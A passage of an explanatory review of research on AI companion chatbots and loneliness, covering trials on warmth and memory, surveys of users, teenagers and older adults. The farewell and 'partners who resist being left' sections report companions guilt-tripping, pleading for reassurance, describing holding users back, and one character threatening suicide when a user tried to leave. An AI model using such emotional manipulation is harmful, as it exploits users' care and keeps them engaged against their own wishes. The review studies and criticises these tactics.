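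The comparison is between two kinds of chatbot, so both could have helped equally. The parallel study is a rough check on that. People who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had chatted once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off, by 0.09. In the main trial, where the assignment was random, the personal group finished 0.06 standard deviations behind the political one. This tiny gap resembles the result of the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything. Chatting about one's feelings every day may take the place of something more absorbing.

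### Memory, names and faces

In the trial, memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their emotional or social health, even though it is the feature we would most expect to turn a series of chats into a relationship. GPT-4o summarised each conversation and the chatbot received the summaries later, much as Jessie's app does with its notes. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had the memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and those without it gave 33.0. Memory also made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (+3.0) and slightly more conscious (+4.5).

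Warmth may have partly substituted for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cool one. A chatbot that asks how someone is coping can give the impression of knowing them.

People in long relationships with companions give memory more credit. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel he truly cared. Her attachment may have other causes. But the trial may also have been a poor setting for memory to matter, because people chose from 25 set topics and talked for ten minutes at most. A friend's memory matters most when it goes back years, and the trial covered only four weeks of short chats.

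No large trial has varied a companion's name, face or voice separately from its manner. The closest evidence is the month-long experiment with Study Bot, which had no name or face, yet users became nearly as attached to it as to their own companions. Appearance seems to matter to some people. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had decided to leave the companion app Kindroid, but went back because its characters could wave and moved their mouths as they talked.

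### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cool one, one more will show signs of becoming dependent. The figure is easy to misread without knowing how they calculated it.

The researchers fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking, based on the ratings after each conversation, and one for wanting, based on the weekly question about sadness. Research on addiction separates the two because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Over time, 45% of participants liked and wanted the AI more, 18% liked and wanted it less, and 14% liked it more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

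This profile was more common with warm versions. The "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology, is one divided by the difference in risk:

1 ÷ (risk with warm AI − risk with cool AI) = 23

The difference is about 4 percentage points, or roughly 25% against 21%. The difference between warm AI with personal topics and cool AI with politics was about 9 points, or 1 in 11.

A person with this profile isn't necessarily dependent in the ordinary sense. The grouping counted only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly was placed with someone in real distress. Sadness rose in the final week for nearly everyone, because the conversations were about to stop. Warm versions also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall, which by itself would put more of their users in the group. Despite the word "harm", warm AI did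 no measurable damage to average well-being. The figure is best read as an early sign that warmth makes people miss a chatbot more than they enjoy it. About a fifth of people showed the same pattern with a chatbot built to be distant.

The model is another limitation. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers had to use one with downloadable weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that was far smaller than the best systems even when the trial ran in spring 2025. The comparison between doses should still be reasonably reliable, since every participant had the same underlying model. The overall level of benefit is more doubtful, because a current model would probably understand people's problems better and repeat itself less, and the sense of being understood might then fade more slowly.

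### When the user says goodbye

The features so far have been ones a user might want, but a companion's character can also serve the company when the user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12% in the week-long experiment with Jessie, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

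The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and judged each reply by hand. The share of manipulative replies was:

- PolyBuzz, 59%
- Talkie, 57%
- Replika, 31%
- Character.AI, 26.5%
- Chai, 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, 0%

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

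A friend might say a few of these lines, and "You're leaving already?" is hardly sinister by itself. The audit also can't show that anyone at the companies planned them. They could come from users, who write many of the characters on several of the apps, or from fiction in the training data, which would contain many dramatic exits. Chai has published its method for choosing the replies most likely to keep people writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps that used such tactics, so training that rewards engagement seems a less likely explanation.

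To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

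| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Saying it is too soon to go | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kept people longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the other effects, as people stayed to object. Enjoyment explained none of them. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% did so politely, including one who offered to be back after eight that evening. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It worked best of the five and annoyed people least, so a company that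 watched only its ratings and cancellations would have no reason to drop it.

These effects are small, the participants were paid and had to say goodbye on cue, and nobody measured loneliness. An extra minute and a half of chat won't make anyone lose a friend. Guilt made no difference, as the researchers had expected, because it usually arises between people who are already close and these participants had met the character only 15 minutes earlier. A fair test of guilt would need people who have had a companion for months.

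### Partners who resist being left

Chen and Hiniker's study covers only sixteen such people. The researchers interviewed them and asked them to share extracts from their chat histories, which thirteen did. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later to take part in the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her very much.

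Other companions asked for care long before anyone mentioned leaving. One asked its user every morning whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. When a student told another that he was tired of studying, it wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he dropped the subject to reassure it. In the worst case, a Character.AI character based on a mentally ill figure from a novel threatened to kill itself when its user tried to end the relationship. This frightened her so much that she is reluctant to try another AI relationship.

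The researchers call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. They recruited participants partly by contacting people who had posted online about their AI relationships, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show that the behaviour also occurs outside companion apps. Six of the sixteen participants had relationships with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and the student who had to reassure his companion was using ChatGPT.

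The same fictions can also comfort people. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photo of where she was, and it recommended a nearby restaurant, saying it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made this up, but said that at that moment she was no longer lonely. A rule against companions inventing a life of their own would have prevented this exchange as well as the pleading.

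### Teenagers and the sense of someone there

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) offers an account of how the features combine, drawing on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Some teenagers described practising a declaration of love on a chatbot before making it to a classmate. Others felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because the chatbot seemed hurt, although they knew it wasn't real.

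The researchers trace the sense of a two-way relationship to three things. The chatbot replies to what the person has just said, which they call a responsive present. It builds a shared past through memory and a familiar way of talking. Its stable personality, with apparent feelings and preferences, makes it seem like someone, or a social other. Older technologies lacked at least one of these. A character in a novel can be vivid but can't reply, and ELIZA could reply but built no shared past with its users.

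The British trial is a partial test of this account. All its chatbots were responsive, so it could not test the first element. Making the chatbots warmer, which is close to the third element, produced attachment, but giving them a memory hardly did. The Reddit posts suggest why memory might still matter. Teenagers wrote about repeatedly reminding a character of things it had forgotten, copying old chats into new accounts, and mourning a character after an update changed its personality. A shared past may contribute less to forming an attachment than to the pain of losing it, which a four-week trial would mostly miss.

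The posts can't show how many teenagers have these experiences. The search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, social problems or attempts to cut down, so the sample is bound to over-represent troubled users. The researchers also inferred each writer's age from the text.

Namvarpour and colleagues propose changes for each element:

| Element | Risk | Proposed change |
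|---|---|---|
| Responsive present | Constant reassurance is hard to put down | Let conversations reach a natural end; offer practical help or a referral to a person where that suits better |
| Shared past | The companion comes to seem irreplaceable | Let users see, correct, delete and export what it remembers |
| Social other | Users feel responsible for its feelings | No jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves; no claims to be conscious |

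The proposed "companion harness" is software around the model that would enforce these limits, instead of relying on the model to follow them. It would check each reply against the role and limits the user had chosen, and flag farewells that use guilt. Some open-source companions already enforce similar limits with ordinary code.

Nobody has tested the harness, and parts of it could backfire. The researchers acknowledge that giving users more control over a companion's memories might deepen attachment and make losing the companion feel more personal. The proposal to make goodbyes easier has the best support. In the farewell experiments, manipulative replies held people's attention without increasing their enjoyment, and Flourish let users leave all 200 times.

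## Who gains and who loses

Most of these experiments report only average effects, so they can't show whether Zhang Qiyang and her colleagues in Singapore are right that companions help people who have close relationships more than they help isolated people.

Surveys of users support part of the Singapore theory. People with few friends are a little more likely to use chatbots for company, and people who use them for company are less happy. But the surveys don't show that chatbots harm isolated people more than others, and one result in the most detailed survey hints that they may harm isolated people less.

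### Friends and companionship on Character.AI

Yutong Zhang's team at Stanford ran that one-off survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and later followed it up for a year. The results are in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. The researchers scored the size of each participant's close network by asking how many relatives and how many friends they could talk to about private matters. As in the follow-up, only one of the six statements about well-being concerned loneliness.

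Only 12% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, over entertainment, productivity and curiosity. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot. Among the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Some of those conversations were probably love scenes in a story, which a classifier can mistake for companionship.

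The study's best-known finding is a chain from few friends to companionship to lower well-being. For each standard deviation by which a person's network was smaller, the chance that they mainly wanted companionship was about 3 percentage points higher. People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively. Multiplying the two gives a rough size for the whole chain:

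0.03 × 0.48 ≈ 0.014 points

Having a network one standard deviation smaller went with a difference of about 0.5 points in well-being, and companionship use could account for only about 3% of that. This figure is approximate because the researchers estimated the two links separately. Single users were also slightly less likely than people with partners to give companionship as their main reason for use.

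### Does it matter how many friends a user has?

If the Singapore theory is right, companionship use should go with a larger drop in well-being among people with few friends. Zhang and colleagues looked for this and found no significant difference. From another test, they concluded that any difference was too small to matter. That conclusion may be too strong, because at one end of the confidence interval companionship would go with a half-point drop for people with small networks and no drop for people with large ones, much as the theory predicts. The estimate is imprecise because only about 130 participants named companionship as their main reason for use.

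A clearer result concerned intensive use for any purpose. The researchers' estimates amount to this equation, with use and network size both in standard deviations from the average:

well-being = 0.25 × use + 0.51 × network − 0.11 × use × network

The table applies it to people one standard deviation above or below the average on each. Zero is the score of an average user.

| | Light user | Heavy user | Difference |
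|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

People with many friends were better off than people with few, but the gap was smaller among heavy chatbot users (0.80 points) than among light users (1.24). The researchers take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the gap is smaller mainly because heavy users with few friends were much better off than light users with few friends, as would also be expected if chatbots made up for some missing company. Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. These users were worse off than people with many friends, but better off than light users with few friends.

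The link between intensive use and higher well-being is only a correlation. The measure of use included emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent on them, and cheerful people may answer every question more warmly. In the analysis based on chat histories, intensive use was no longer associated with higher well-being.

### What people confide

Confiding in someone usually goes with closeness and well-being. Among Character.AI users who mainly wanted something other than companionship, willingness to confide did go with slightly higher well-being, by 0.08 points per standard deviation. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, the relationship was reversed:

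0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 points

Users' existing distress may be one reason that greater disclosure is associated with lower well-being. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. People in that much trouble have more to confide and lower well-being to begin with, so the chatbot may not have caused either. Confiding in a program that can't respond adequately may also leave people feeling worse, or keep them from telling someone who could help.

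The survey asked all its questions at one time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, told Stanford HAI that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but this is a claim about change, which the survey didn't measure. The reversal also depended on how the researchers identified companionship users. When they used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated main reason for using them, the difference was much smaller and not significant.

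### Seven profiles of companion users

For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes of the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot every week for at least a month, most often Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. They measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA scale and found no significant link between people's scores and how often they chatted. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness (a correlation of 0.10).

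Even that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for personality, social network and "problematic use", which includes losing control over chatbot use or feeling low without it. The strongest predictors of loneliness were neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and a small social network.

Long sessions may harm people by leading to problematic use, and adjusting for problematic use would then remove part of that harm from the estimate. The researchers calculated that part separately and found it was small, about 0.02 standard deviations of loneliness for each standard deviation of session length. In this sample, then, the time people spent chatting was only weakly related to how lonely they were.

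They then used k-means clustering, a method that sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that members of each group resemble one another. It gave seven profiles:

| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High |
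| AI-wary light | 12% | Low to average | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Average, in short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Very low | Average |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users are the most interesting pair because both scored high on problematic use. The next table shows how many standard deviations each group was from the average user.

| | Fulfilled dependent | Lonely moderate |
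|---|---|---|
| Session length | +0.68 | −0.27 |
| Frequency of use | +0.46 | +0.23 |
| Problematic use | +0.75 | +0.59 |
| Loneliness | −0.24 | +0.68 |

A typical "fulfilled dependent" user talks to a chatbot for a long time and is strongly attached to it, but still sees enough of other people and thinks the chatbot has improved those relationships. A typical "lonely moderate" user has few contacts, uses the chatbot for comfort and company, and would rather talk to it than to a person.

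Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes, depending on the user. But the two groups' use wasn't very similar, since the lonely group had much shorter sessions. This difference makes it harder to blame long sessions for loneliness, but it also weakens the comparison. The groups were also almost certain to differ in loneliness, because it was one of the traits used to sort people into them.

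The groups also overlap. Their silhouette score, which measures how distinct clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.04, so many people would have fitted a neighbouring group about as well. The profiles are a reminder that heavy users aren't all lonely, but a doctor couldn't use them to predict which patients would benefit from a companion chatbot.

### Students who credited Replika

Some users are sure a companion helped them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. The researchers compare the 90% with 53% of American students in earlier research, though different questions could explain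 some of the gap.

Yet 90% of the same students reported medium or high social support. Someone can have a family who would lend them money and still have nobody who really understands them, and companion chatbots may appeal most to people with that kind of loneliness.

When the students described what Replika did for them, half mentioned friendship or company and 18% mentioned something like therapy. About 24% described changes in their lives, such as handling a relationship better, while 37% reported no benefit. Thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

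Such accounts are good evidence of what people went through and what they believe helped, but they can't show what would have happened without the app. The survey had no comparison group of non-users, left out people who had given up on Replika within a month, and couldn't reach anyone the app had failed in a crisis. At the time, Replika combined its language model with exchanges that psychologists had scripted, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Those features may account for some of the reported benefit. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a later review, cites the 3% alongside a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

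Later studies with control groups give mixed support to the students' view. Replika users became less lonely in the five-month study but not in the three-week trial, where some people credited the app with improvements that didn't appear in their social health scores.

### Young people

Surveys of young people give very different figures for AI companionship, mainly because they ask different questions.

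The largest survey cited here, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar share from a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, and adds that most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. In YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025), 39% had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, but only 6% trusted AI more than a real person.

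| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gault | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Crossmap News | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Having an AI companion | Over a third |
| YouthLink Scotland | Young people | Asking a chatbot for advice, company or support | 39% |
| eSafety | Australians aged 10–17 | Ever using a companion app | 8% |

The Australian figure is much lower partly because it covers younger children, but also because it counts only dedicated apps.

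Most young people who use AI for company also have friends. In the Gallup study, 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If 33% used AI as a companion, at least 26% must have had both (33 + 93 − 100), or nearly four-fifths of the companion users. Under the Singapore theory, most of them are well placed to use a chatbot as a supplement.

Young people who used AI as a friend still reported more loneliness. The researchers say their data can't show whether loneliness led them to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship, so this use may be one sign of a mostly online social life.

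People's own ratings of a remedy are weak evidence that it reduces loneliness. In the same study, about six in ten people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who scrolled rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

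### Older and isolated adults

The argument for companions is strongest for people who can't easily find company any other way, such as Bloom's 80-year-old with dementia. But few older people use chatbots for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 YouGov survey of more than 4,000 American internet users, 27% of whom had used a chatbot for social or emotional purposes in the previous six months. The share was 36% among people aged 18 to 29, 38% among those 30 to 49, 17% among those 50 to 64, and 14% among those 65 and over.

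The 27% of internet users counted as using AI socially include people who used a chatbot for entertainment. Only a fifth of them, or about 5% of internet users, had turned to one for companionship when they felt lonely. The survey also left out people who never go online, who are often old. A few respondents were people whom chatbots might be expected to help, including one who was isolated by poor health and relied on AI for their social needs. But the survey had no loneliness scale, so it can't show whether such people are better off. Among all the social users, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 7% said it sometimes made them feel lonely.

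Trials with older people have mostly tested robots, voice assistants and older chatbots. In the 12-week study of older people living alone, everyone had a voice assistant, and loneliness fell among those who also had an enhanced daily routine.

A conventional voice assistant mainly answers requests and runs set routines. It doesn't keep up a character, ask how yesterday's hospital appointment went or say that it has missed anyone. A generative companion might therefore hold an isolated person's interest for longer, but it might also create an attachment that a voice assistant wouldn't. The study provides little evidence on either possibility. It suggests that having something to do at a regular time may help, and a companion could offer that without claiming to care.

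### Trials and surveys reach different people

Most trials have studied people who are easy to recruit, while the people the debate is about appear mainly in surveys.

| Group | Main evidence on chatbots and loneliness |
|---|---|
| Paid online volunteers | Randomised trials of up to four weeks |
| University students | A two-week randomised trial, a five-month study with a control group, and the survey by Maples and colleagues |
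| Regular users of companion apps | The surveys by Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, and a follow-up after a year |
| Teenagers | Surveys and Reddit posts |
| Older people living alone | Surveys, and small trials of robots and voice assistants |

Even a trial that included both lonely and well-connected people might not show which group gained more. Researchers have to estimate the chatbot's effect in each half of the sample and subtract one from the other. Each estimate rests on half as many people, and the subtraction combines their errors, so the difference is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many participants. The three-week Replika trial could reliably detect an overall effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. A difference between people with many friends and people with few would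 have had to be about 0.9 to be detected as reliably, which is nearly twice the effect of a good human programme.
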